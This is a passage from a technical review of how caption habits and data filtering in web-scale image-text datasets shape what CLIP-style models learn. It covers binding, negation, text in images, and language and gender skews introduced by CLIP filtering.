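Separating the effect of group size from that of naming habits would require counting how often captions mention race or gender for each group. This is possible because the labels from Girrbach and colleagues can be matched with LAION-400M's public captions.

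## What captions mention and what they leave out

A caption covers only a little of what its picture shows. A photograph of a harbour may include forty boats, a church and a man mending a net, while its alt-text reads only "Whitby harbour". CLIP's loss depends on how well the encoders match the photograph with those two words. The net can affect the image's embedding only if it helps the encoders match images with captions.

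### From naming habits to weights

Suppose 1% of the photographs in a data set have a lighthouse as their main subject, and 80% of their captions contain the word "lighthouse". Another 1% have a lighthouse in the background, and 4% of their captions contain the word. If no other caption uses it, the word appears in 0.84% of all captions. Its PMI is then 4.6 with a photograph whose main subject is a lighthouse and 1.6 with a photograph that has one in the background. At a temperature of 0.01, that gap in PMI corresponds to a gap of 0.03 in cosine similarity. Even a perfect model would give the background lighthouse a lower score, because the score reflects how likely people are to mention a thing.

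If no caption mentions the lighthouse's brickwork, training does not directly reward the encoder for representing it. The encoder may still represent it if brickwork helps to predict other words, such as "Victorian".

The matching task also stops rewarding extra detail fairly soon. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts, each true of half the images, would single out one image in a batch of 32,768 about 97% of the time. A twenty-first would add little, which helps explain the feature suppression that Baade and colleagues describe.

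*CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari et al., 2025) proves something similar for an idealised case in which a caption's content is a list of independent numbers. As the list gets longer, the cosine between unrelated captions approaches 0, while the cosine between a matching image and caption stays at 1. Both remain true if the encoders ignore a fixed number of entries, so an incomplete embedding reaches the same loss as a complete one. In practice, embeddings are finite and some captions in a batch differ only in a detail, so the penalty for omissions is not exactly zero. The proof does not predict what a model will omit.

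### Large objects and first words

Abbasi and colleagues made ComCO, a set of about 190,000 computer-drawn images, to measure what CLIP emphasises. Each image contains two to five objects from a set of 72 everyday objects, with one drawn larger than the others. The captions only list the objects, as in "pizza and apple and desk".

To test the text encoder, researchers took captions naming four objects and checked which single-object caption had the most similar embedding. If the encoder weighted the objects equally, each would be the closest match 25% of the time. The first-named object was the closest match 50% of the time in an OpenAI model, 58% in SigLIP, 64% in a LAION-trained model and 71% in a model trained on DataComp's data. The fourth was the closest match 4% to 10% of the time.

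In the equivalent test on images, the large object came closest 65% of the time in the OpenAI model and 78% to 85% of the time in the other three. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* gives different figures for this test, from 68% to 96% across eight models. In COCO photographs, where object sizes vary naturally, the largest object came closest only 37% to 44% of the time.

The embeddings still contain some information about the smaller objects. In the supplement, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings of four-object scenes identified the large object almost every time and each small one 12% to 31% of the time, compared with about 1% for random guessing among 72 objects.

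Abbasi and colleagues attribute CLIP's bias toward large objects to the image encoder's architecture rather than to captions. Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches of equal size, so a large object fills more patches. The researchers found the same bias in other vision transformers.

Researchers have traced the word-order effect to captions. In a random sample of 200,000 LAION pairs, they used a language model to find the objects in each caption and a second program to measure their area in the image. Captions usually mentioned the largest object early. They propose that an image's embedding leans towards its largest object and the caption tends to name that object first, so matching images with captions teaches the text encoder to favour whatever comes first.

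Several results fit this account. Two text encoders trained without images, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, had a slight bias toward the last object. In a LAION-trained CLIP model, the bias toward the first object grew steadily between 2 billion and 10 billion training examples. In most CLIP text encoders, each word can draw only on the words before it, but a version without this restriction had the same bias. However, Abbasi and colleagues did not train a model on captions with the objects in random order, which would test the mechanism directly. Caption writers may also put the subject first regardless of its size.

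Word order can determine whether CLIP picks the right caption. The OpenAI model chose correctly for 99.6% of ComCO images when the right caption began with the largest object and the wrong one began with an object that was not in the image. When these objects came last, its accuracy fell to 52.2%.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

CLIP often fails to distinguish "a red cup and a green plate" from "a green cup and a red plate". Researchers call this a failure of binding, because the model detects the colours and the objects but does not match each colour to its object. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) asked in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP* whether the training data could be responsible.

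In an initial manual examination of 100 image-caption pairs from Conceptual 12M, about 95% of the images had more than one object, and the captions mentioned roughly 60% of the objects. The captions gave no attributes for most objects. About 90% of the images had at least one object that stood out from the others.

They then trained small CLIP models on artificial images in which they could control these properties. Each image contained one or two handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and three other attributes, with captions such as "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". To test binding, they checked whether the correct caption scored higher than one with an attribute swapped between the digits, a test that random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

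In the ideal data, every image had two digits, neither stood out, and the caption described both with an average of 3.5 attributes each. Gurung and colleagues then replaced one property at a time with its realistic value.

| Training data | Binding accuracy, averaged over six attributes |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 82.8% |
| Ideal, but only 60% of captions mention both digits | 83.9% |
| Ideal, but 5% of images have a single digit | 81.6% |
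| Ideal, but one digit stands out in 90% of images | 57.4% |
| Ideal, but captions give 0.57 attributes per digit | 55.2% |
| Realistic in all four respects | 51.9% |

Leaving a whole object out of many captions did no harm on its own, but leaving out attributes nearly destroyed binding. The effect of making one digit stand out is more surprising, because the captions in that run still described both digits. The only difference was that, in 90% of the images, one digit was in the centre and came first in the caption. Gurung and colleagues suspect that the encoders then match images with captions mainly by the central digit. If so, predictably emphasising one object can harm binding almost as much as leaving words out of the captions.

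More detail did not always help either, as binding became worse above about 3.5 attributes per digit. An unordered list of that many attributes is enough to identify an image within a batch, so matching each attribute to its digit doesn't help the model further. Colour was often slow to bind for a similar reason. It had seven possible values, more than any other attribute, so knowing that an image contained something green and a 6 ruled out most of the alternatives.

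With a larger model and larger batches, training on ideal data gave at least 98% accuracy for every attribute, but training on realistic data gave an average of only 59%. Gurung and colleagues also tried NegCLIP, a training method that adds captions with swapped words to each batch as wrong answers. On realistic data, this raised colour accuracy from 50% to 77%, still well below the 95% from ordinary training on ideal data.

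The experiment shows that CLIP's design can learn binding, and that common captioning habits are enough to prevent it. However, digits on a black grid are very different from web photographs, and 100 pairs are a small sample for judging what is realistic.

When binding fails, the embeddings may still contain information about which attributes belong to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple classifiers recovered the attributes of particular objects from text embeddings with more than 80% accuracy, however many objects there were. For images, accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Some loss in crowded scenes may occur whatever the captions contain, as *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues, but much of the problem seems to be that the two encoders store this information in forms that cosine similarity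 does not match up.

### Writing in the picture

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* also found that, across LAION's two billion English pairs, an average of 15.4% of the words in a caption appeared as writing in the image. The figure rose to 30.5% when near matches were counted to allow for mistakes by the text-reading software. In a third of all pairs, the caption and the image shared at least one exact word.

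When a caption repeats writing that appears in the image, an encoder can match the two by reading, without recognising anything else. OpenAI's CLIP clearly does some of this. For images with writing, the average cosine similarity between image and caption was 0.336. Painting over the writing lowered it to 0.297, while painting over randomly placed areas lowered it only to 0.326.

To see what such pairs teach a model, the researchers trained new CLIP models with the same settings on subsets of three million pairs each.

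| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| No writing in the image | 22.8% | 28.2% |
| Writing in every image | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Writing, but none of the caption's words | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| Writing that includes at least 30% of the caption's words | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| Writing that includes all of the caption's words | 1.2% | 10.2% |

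Text in training images does little harm unless the caption repeats it. A model trained on images whose text didn't match the caption did almost as well as one trained on a random sample. The comparison is imperfect, because images whose captions repeat their text include many posters, advertisements and presentation slides, and a model trained on few pictures of animals will do badly on ImageNet even if it doesn't learn to read. Captions that overlap more with the text in the image also tend to be shorter.

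Learning to read text in images has benefits too. When the researchers repeated the comparison with BLIP, a model that can also answer questions about images, training only on images with writing raised its accuracy on questions about text in images from 15.4% to 19.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 71.1% to 68.9%.

The overlap was smaller in Conceptual 12M, at 6.2% for exact matches and 16.8% with near matches included. Its makers, unlike LAION's, did not use CLIP to choose pairs, so LAION's overlap may come from its selection method as well as from caption writers.

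### Early sentences and false details

Web captions are short, which leaves CLIP poorly prepared for longer descriptions. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's CLIP, a LAION-trained model, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on the first two sentences of detailed image descriptions. Adding the uninformative sentence "This is a photo." at the start made all four models worse at matching descriptions with images, and the two SigLIP models much worse. Swapping the two original sentences also lowered accuracy for every model, by 8.5 percentage points for SigLIP 2.

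Longer training captions do not necessarily solve this. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions of several sentences, lost 9.7 points of accuracy when Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of a description, and 17.1 points when they deleted the first sentence. The swap is the fairer test of whether position matters, because deleting a sentence also removes information. They attribute the problem to the way people and language models write long captions, with a one-sentence summary followed by the details. The summary is usually enough to identify the image, so training does little to teach the model to use the rest.

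The paper's own version, DeBias-CLIP, trains on the same long captions but removes the summary, samples from the remaining sentences and adds padding in front. It matched both long and short descriptions better and was less sensitive to sentence order. Because only the captions changed, these results support the view that caption structure causes much of the bias.

CLIP also tends to score a description higher when words are added to it, even if they are false. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, added one plausible but wrong detail to short, correct descriptions of COCO images. For an image of elephants near a log, for instance, they compared "log" with "log and zebras". CLIP scored the correct description higher in only 34.0% of 509 comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 40.2% when the false detail was an object and 27.8% when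 it was a relation, such as elephants being *away from* the log.

An ideal model would reject these additions, because a caption that nobody would write for an image has a very low PMI with it. But the wrong captions in a training batch come from other images and usually differ from the right one in many ways, so the model rarely has to compare a correct caption with a copy that has one mistake. Some of the effect may also come from a preference for longer text, since "log" alone looks less like a normal caption.

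Text embeddings are particularly weak at capturing relations. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) generated captions of up to five sentences and changed one spatial relation in each, for example from "on" to "beneath". The embeddings of the original and changed captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, compared with 0.943 when a colour was changed instead. Both figures are high partly because most of the caption stayed the same. The gap between them may partly reflect the size of the edit, since a colour change could affect several sentences while a relation change affected only one.

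A further test avoids some of this difficulty. Garg and Shani trained a simple classifier to identify the relation from the caption's embedding, then tested it on the altered captions. It identified the new relation only 7 percentage points more often than chance, compared with 37 points for a classifier given only word counts. For colour, the two classifiers were nearly equal, at 31 and 33 points above chance. Even when the caption was just the edited sentence, CLIP's embedding kept about half of the signal about relations that word counts provide, but almost all of the signal about colour.

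The text encoder still holds the information at the position of the word "beneath", where a classifier could identify it almost perfectly. Most of it disappears when the encoder condenses the caption into one embedding. Garg and Shani do not link this loss to the training data, but one would expect it if relations seldom helped to match captions with images.

### What people do not bother to write

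People leave out whatever they expect others to already know or not care about. Linguists call the resulting distortion reporting bias. In written English, for example, "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", although breathing is the more common activity.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) argues that image captions have the same bias. It draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that speakers try to give as much information as their listeners need and no more. Someone describing a picture of two pets will usually write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" suggests that the position matters. They will hardly ever mention what is absent, such as a parrot.

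They therefore predicted that captions would rarely express position, number, negation or time. They searched several data sets for relevant words and checked 100 captions of each kind by hand to see whether the words described something visible in the image. The table gives the estimated share of captions in which they did.

| Training data | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
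| LAION-2B | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

Molmo and LLaVA both answer questions about images, and both were trained partly on captions and answers written by language models or instructed annotators. The COCO figures show that people who describe pictures for a research project mention position and number far more often than people who write alt-text, but use negation no more often.

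Even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions, which would be plenty for most objects. Kamath and colleagues explain that a word such as "before" needs many more examples than "black" because the images it describes have less in common. Black shoes and a black horse share a visible property, but a photograph taken before a football match looks nothing like one taken before an exam. The word "before" also appears in fewer captions than "black".

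This also explains why leaving obvious details out of captions sometimes does no harm. People write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" because yellow is the normal colour. Models still recognise yellow bananas, since they can learn "yellow" and "banana" from other captions.

Open models averaged 54 points below people on tests of the four skills. Using larger models, more data or captions translated from other languages did not by itself produce the skills. More captions from the same kinds of writers will leave out the same things.

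### Why CLIP ignores "no"

Negation is the clearest case. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), CLIP correctly answered 82% of multiple-choice questions about what a picture contained, but only 3% of those about what it did not contain, which is well below chance. CLIP tends to choose statements such as "This image does not include a dog" for pictures of dogs, because the word "dog" matches the picture and "not" has little effect.

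Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, examined LAION-400M to find out why these models handle negation poorly. Only 0.70% of its captions contain a negation, and many of these have nothing to do with what the picture shows. One caption for a photograph of ribs reads "You will NOT fail with this technique". Even relevant captions can be misleading, since a "no dogs" sign usually has a picture of a dog on it. The makeup of training batches makes the problem worse. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that they rarely contain the same description with and without "not".

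To test whether better captions would help, Park and colleagues generated 229,000 captions that mention something absent. For most of them, a language model suggested an object one might expect in the scene, a second model confirmed it wasn't there, and the caption mentioned its absence. They fine-tuned only CLIP's text encoder on these captions. For the smallest of four models, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.2% at deciding whether an image matched a statement that something was present or absent. ImageNet accuracy fell by only one point.

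The content of the new captions mattered as well as their number. Mentioning plausible absent objects raised accuracy by one to six points more than mentioning random ones. An earlier model, CoN-CLIP, was also trained on captions with negation, but these served as wrong answers. CoN-CLIP did worse than the original CLIP in five of the six comparisons that Park and colleagues report.

These results show that suitable captions can improve CLIP's handling of negation, but part of the gain may come from the model's evident adaptation to COCO's images and style. Most of the new captions were extended versions of COCO captions, and accuracy at finding COCO images from ordinary descriptions also rose, from 54.8% to 68.0%.

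Some researchers doubt that data are the main problem. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem is how CLIP defines and compares image-text relationships. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) describes a theoretical argument that no CLIP-like space can represent both basic content and negation. Park and colleagues' model is still far from perfect, which is compatible with both explanations.

Changing the scoring rule can also greatly improve accuracy without further training. In *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026), a LAION-trained CLIP model answered 24.8% of questions about COCO images correctly with ordinary cosines, about the same as guessing. With rules that lower a caption's score when the image contains something negated in the caption, it answered 82.4% correctly. The training data had therefore been enough for the model to detect the relevant objects, but in its text embeddings "no" did not reverse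 the effect of the following word.

### Richer captions

If omissions in captions cause these failures, asking people to caption the same pictures differently should help. Kamath and colleagues tested different projects' annotator instructions on the same COCO images. Instructions from the LLaVA and Molmo projects produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as COCO's own. With instructions written to elicit such details, people also mentioned negation and time. Fine-tuning on the resulting captions improved models' performance on these skills.

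The images stay the same while the captions change, so this evidence shows that the omissions come from what people think the task requires, and that a model can learn from the missing information once someone supplies it. But fine-tuning does not prove that the original omissions caused all of the failure, since a small set of well-chosen examples might also compensate for a weakness in the training objective.

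Richer captions work better when the model has to use their details. Kargi and colleagues divided captions into short phrases, such as "brown horse" or "horse near barn", and trained CLIP to prefer each one to a slightly altered false version. Accuracy on their test of false details rose from 34.0% to 76.4%. NegCLIP, which uses altered versions of whole captions, reached 53.8%. Adding a correct detail to a description also raised the new model's score more often than it raised the other models' scores, so the new model had not simply learned to prefer short descriptions.

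Another approach is to look for existing captions whose details matter. Go, Lee and Choi (2026), in *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, replaced nouns in captions with nonsense words and measured how much CLIP's score for the image fell. If replacing "barn" hardly changes the score, CLIP was not using that word to match the pair. After removing obvious mismatches, they kept the half of Conceptual 3M where these replacements lowered the score most. A model trained on this half scored 1.9 points higher on a test of relations than one trained on all the data. The gain is modest, perhaps because the method relies on an existing CLIP model, which may overlook the relations the new model should learn.

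Long captions can also reduce the number of images a model needs. Lavoie and colleagues cite models that became competitive at image search after training on millions of images with detailed captions, instead of hundreds of millions with short ones. But longer captions are not enough if they all emphasise the same things. Gurung and colleagues suggest sometimes leaving the most prominent object out of a caption, so the model must match the image using what remains. DeBias-CLIP applies a similar idea to whole sentences, and it improved on Long-CLIP by training on less of each caption.

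## What collection and filtering remove

Collection and filtering can keep a photograph of a lighthouse from reaching the model at all, whereas a caption writer who fails to mention the lighthouse leaves the photograph in the data. The last filter for LAION-5B reduced about 50 billion image-text pairs to 5.85 billion.

### From web page to training pair

The early steps are simple. Hong and colleagues describe how the LAION and DataComp pipelines take only images with alt-text, then try to download each one and drop those with dead links. DataComp also deletes exact duplicates and copies of test images, and LAION discards very short captions and extremely small or large images.

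Building an English data set also requires software to detect each caption's language, which is hard when the alt-text is only a few words long. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) includes examples from DataComp's pool in which the software misidentified "PURPLE AZALEAS UP CLOSE" as Cantonese and a Chinese caption about a school trip to Waiheke Island as German.

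Filters for nudity and toxic language can discard harmless material and miss harmful material. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive, so a toxicity filter may discard harmless captions. They did not measure this for DataComp, but they looked for material that its filters had missed. Among about 400,000 pairs from websites that the internet company Cloudflare could categorise, 4,104 came from sites in its categories for pornography, violence and similar content. Of these, 211 had sexually explicit captions. If the full CommonPool has the same proportions, it contains about 130 million pairs from such sites. In 2023 the researcher David Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which led LAION to withdraw the set that December.

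### How one model selects the next model's data

The last step, CLIP filtering, uses one of OpenAI's CLIP models to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and discards pairs that score below a threshold. The threshold was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp's standard CLIP filter keeps the top 30% of pairs, which puts the threshold at 0.281 with a smaller CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the scores.

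Filtering this way makes the next model's training data depend on OpenAI's model. In an ideal model, the cosine follows the PMI of image and caption in that model's own training data, here the unpublished WebImageText. The filter therefore favours pairs whose kinds of image and caption appeared together unusually often in WebImageText. For a rare concept such as the sweet "anarsa", the average cosine between the word and pictures of it is 0.19, so any of these thresholds would probably remove most correctly captioned photographs of the sweet. A model trained on the remaining pairs would have few chances to learn the word.

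*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP filtering to distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing "teacher". The comparison is only partly right, because the new model receives the filtered pairs but not the teacher's scores, and it can learn things from those pairs that the teacher got wrong. For example, the model trained on DataComp-1B beat OpenAI's model on ImageNet. A more accurate CLIP model also does not always make a better filter, according to research that Hong and colleagues cite.

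### An audit of CommonPool

To find out what CLIP filtering removes, Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter, with the larger CLIP model, to the smallest version of CommonPool. The filter kept 3.84 million of the 12.8 million pairs. They then compared pass rates, the percentage of each kind of pair that was kept.

Pass rates differed greatly by language. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of those passed. Since about 30% of all pairs pass, the rate for other languages must have been around 20%, and English must have risen to about 57% of what remained. Among common languages, Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next-highest rates. Languages rarer in the pool generally had lower rates. Hong and colleagues call this removal of a larger share of already scarce material "exclusion amplification."

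They found a similar but weaker effect for gender. Amazon's face-analysis software, Rekognition, found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. It labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. The pattern varied with age. Girls were more common than boys in the pool and passed the filter more often, but above the age of 20, men were more common and passed more often.

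Exclusion amplification is a tendency with exceptions, and the results for race are one. Hong and colleagues matched each face to the most similar ones in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. Faces matched to White subjects made up 66.8% of the total but passed the filter less often than those matched to Latino or Black subjects. Only faces matched to Asian subjects had a lower pass rate.

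Captions with terms such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed filtering much less often than captions with other identity terms. Captions with the word "technology" passed more often when they also had words for men than when they had words for women, while the reverse was true of "queen". Captions with "person" also passed more often with words for men, which would strengthen the link between "person" and men described earlier.

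Pass rates also varied by the source of the image. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. Many stock-photo captions are written to help customers find a picture by its contents, so they probably suit the filter better than a family's holiday captions do. Pairs from American and British news sites passed more often than those from news sites elsewhere, and pairs from web addresses with Western country endings passed more often than those from most others. These regional gaps shrank, and some disappeared, when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, so much of the apparent preference for Western countries is a preference for English.

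### What the audit can and cannot show

All these identity labels are guesses. Rekognition offers only "male" and "female", and the analysis leaves out pictures of couples and crowds. The word "gay" in a caption does not establish who is in the photograph. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from the word analysis because these mostly described clothes. The matching method for race uses CLIP's own embeddings, so it measures which faces CLIP places together. On faces with known labels, it was right 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latino women. Hong and colleagues also infer a website's country partly from its IP address, which may only locate a rented server.

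Even with perfect labels, a low pass rate would not prove that the filter had treated a group unfairly. If websites in one country tend to use file names as alt-text, a faultless filter would also remove many of their pairs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, such as the identity word in an otherwise identical caption. Hong and colleagues left that for later research. Their counts show how the filter changed the mix of data. Because Hong and colleagues trained no models, evidence of how that change affects the embeddings has to come from other experiments.

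### Training on English or on everything

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models on three versions of Google's WebLI: the English pairs only, the pairs in all languages, and those same pairs with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models per version to measure random variation, each for 10 billion examples.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
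|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |

The English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, while the model trained on all languages identified it correctly. On the two object tests, the untranslated data made almost no difference. The test labels are in English, which puts a model trained on a lot of text in other languages at a disadvantage, and translation removes that disadvantage.

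A small average change can hide larger changes for particular groups. Dollar Street records the monthly income of the homes in its photographs. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of items in the richest homes and 29.9% in homes with under $200 a month, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points.

The first two rows of the table show why builders filter. For years, they usually tested new models on ImageNet and COCO, whose images come mostly from a few Western countries. With a fixed training budget, each non-English pair also takes the place of an English one. A team that judges its data by these two tests will therefore conclude that non-English pairs hurt performance.

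The conflict is less severe than it appears in the table. Pouget and colleagues also trained on a mix of five parts English data to one part translated global data, which gave 70.3% on ImageNet, almost the same as English alone, and 46.4% on landmarks. Training on the global data first and then on English for the last sixth of the run gave 70.3% on ImageNet and 45.9% on landmarks. Training on English first and then on the global data for the last third gave 49.2% on landmarks but only 68.4% on ImageNet. The data used last in training evidently has a strong influence.

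### Translating first, then filtering

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the usual filters discard pairs with non-English captions that would help even on English tests. They translated all the captions in a 128-million-pair DataComp pool into English, filtered the pool, and trained new CLIP models on the remaining pairs. Their main filter was a data filtering network, a CLIP-like model built to choose training pairs. Each new CLIP model processed 128 million examples during training.

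| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| Translated captions, filtered | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
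| Second and fourth sets together | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison, because both models were trained on translated captions and differ only in which pairs the filter chose. Filtering after translation raised accuracy on all three measures. It also cut the share of pairs that were originally English from 58% to 43% and replaced about a third of the images. Translation alone made results worse (second and third rows), probably because translation software handles poorly the fragments common in alt-text.

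The new pairs also brought new captions, so this does not isolate the effect of the new images. Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the images from the fourth row and replacing their captions with ones from a captioning model. The model trained on these pairs got better at matching images with descriptions, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 28.3%. The researchers suggest that varied images may not help much without the captions people wrote for them, but they call the test exploratory because the captioning model was trained on little multilingual data. The images did differ by language, since a simple classifier could tell those with English captions from the rest with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

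The return of languages that had previously been filtered out explains only part of the gains across regions. When the researchers kept the top 30% of pairs by each method, accuracy on GeoDE's African photographs rose by 5.5 points, more than for any other region, although African languages made up only a small part of the training set. Europe had the second-largest gain.

Pouget and colleagues found that including non-English data lowered ImageNet accuracy, while Nguyen and colleagues found that it raised accuracy. The most likely reason is that their data pools differ in how many good English pairs they contain. WebLI, which Pouget and colleagues used, has so many that data in other languages displaces useful new examples. In the DataComp pool, which Nguyen and colleagues used, good English pairs run out, and a model trained on 16 million of them sees each one eight times. Differences in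 quality filtering are a less likely explanation, because Pouget and colleagues still saw the drop in accuracy after using a filter that removed about 60% of their data.

### Multilingual training since 2025

More recent projects have tried to avoid the trade-off by making everything larger. *MetaCLIP 2* extends Meta's balanced term lists from English to more than 300 languages and uses no CLIP filter. According to its conference slides, the set contains five billion pairs, about two billion of them English. Each language has its own list and its own quota, because a quota large enough for English would hardly limit common concepts in a language with less data. The quotas are set so that rare terms supply about 6% of the matches in every language. In the project's smallest model, using these quotas instead of the English quota everywhere raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.7%.

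Their largest model gave these results:

| Training data | Examples seen | ImageNet | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% |
| Non-English | 17 billion | 71.4% | 68.6% |

Only the data differs between the first two rows. The second model scored 13 points higher on landmarks and less than one point lower on ImageNet. The longer run in the third row used about as many English examples as the first, and its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher than the English model's. This required a large model as well as more computation, since a model the size of OpenAI's largest CLIP still lost 0.7 points on ImageNet with the longer run. The term lists still exclude any caption that matches none of their terms, although Chuang and colleagues describe their approach as having no filter.

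Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion pairs and removed only harmful images and personal information. They compared models trained on all the pairs with models trained on random subsets, giving every model the same total number of examples. For the largest model, going from 10 billion to 100 billion distinct pairs raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.4% to 75.1%. It also raised accuracy at locating Dollar Street homes from 40.9% to 46.3%, using a simple classifier given ten labelled photographs per place. Adding more data did not fix the imbalance between languages. Telugu made up 0.036% of the data, and seven such languages together made up 0.8%. Raising each to 1% improved results in those languages with little loss in the others.

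Wang and colleagues also tested filtering directly, using three English or filtered sets of five billion pairs each. OpenAI's CLIP was the best filter for the Western-oriented tests, but both it and a filter trained on multilingual data lowered results on the culturally diverse tests. The trade-off therefore persists in much larger pools.

Google's SigLIP 2 still learns mostly from English pages. In *SigLIP 2*, its models beat earlier ones on most English tests, often by a wide margin. But on a version of ImageNet with labels in 280 languages, Chuang and colleagues report scores of 40.8% for SigLIP 2, 46.4% for an older multilingual SigLIP and 50.2% for MetaCLIP 2. These models differ in more than their data, so the scores only roughly indicate how the mix of training languages affects performance.

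Researchers are still developing multilingual models in 2026, including the general-purpose *Clipstral* and *SEA-CLIP-Tiny*, a small model for Southeast Asian languages. But a multilingual model can still have learned mostly from English, and tests of language skill may not reveal what it has missed. Pouget and colleagues compared their English-only and global models on a test with captions from native speakers of 36 languages, and found no significant difference when the captions were in English. Many of the test's photographs from non-Western countries appeared to have been taken by tourists, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

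### When accuracy holds but the embeddings change

Excluding data can reduce how much a model retains about where a photograph was taken, even when the model still names the objects in it accurately. In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, the English-only and untranslated global models named GeoDE's objects about equally well, at 91.8% and 92.0%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the country from the image embeddings, using 25 labelled photographs from each country. It was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model and 37.1% with the global one. In the terms used here, the country was less salient in the English-only model, although the objects remained about as salient.

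A filter can also change associations between people and words. Suppose it keeps 30% of pictures of women and 30% of pictures of men overall, but only 20% of the women whose captions say "engineer", compared with 30% of the men. The word then becomes a third less common in captions of women and stays as common in captions of men. In an ideal model, the association of "engineer" with men relative to women would rise by 0.41 on the PMI scale, or about 0.004 in cosine similarity at a temperature of 0.01. The model could still recognise engineers as well as before, since plenty of pictures of them might remain. Removing the same share of every kind of picture of women would not have this effect, because the words used for the remaining women would keep their proportions. The differences that Hong and colleagues found for particular words are therefore more relevant to associations than the overall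 fall in the female share.

None of these studies compared such word associations in models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same pool, so the size of the effect is unknown. Leaving out the quality filter does not by itself remove gender bias. When Wang and colleagues gave their largest model random ImageNet pictures and the labels "Male" and "Female", it chose "Male" 85.0% of the time after training on 10 billion largely unfiltered pairs and 86.6% after training on 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupations, such as "secretary" and "manager", did not weaken either.

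## What models do with combinations and styles missing from their data

Even a collection of 100 billion image-text pairs lacks most of the pictures that someone could take or draw, so any model will keep receiving combinations that were missing from its training data. If each of 1,000 objects could come in 100 combinations of colour and material, next to any of the other 999 objects and in ten artistic styles, there would be about a billion kinds of picture, before counting backgrounds.

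Boisnard claims that the data do not determine what a model can express. This is trivially true if it means only that CLIP can score any text. A stronger interpretation is that the scores are also right for kinds of image that the training set lacks.

The strong reading can be partly true. Suppose a model trained without sketches correctly names 20% of sketches from several hundred options, and an otherwise identical model trained with sketches names 44%. Leaving out sketches more than halves accuracy, but 20% is still far above chance. A useful experiment therefore reports the model's accuracy alongside chance accuracy and the accuracy of the same model trained with the missing data.

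### Captions as sums of parts

CLIP's text encoder processes all the words of "a green bike" together, so nothing guarantees that the embedding has a separate part for "green". Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), found that it roughly does. They approximate the embedding of a caption with attribute *a* and object *o* as

$$u_{a,o} \approx u_0 + u_a + u_o$$

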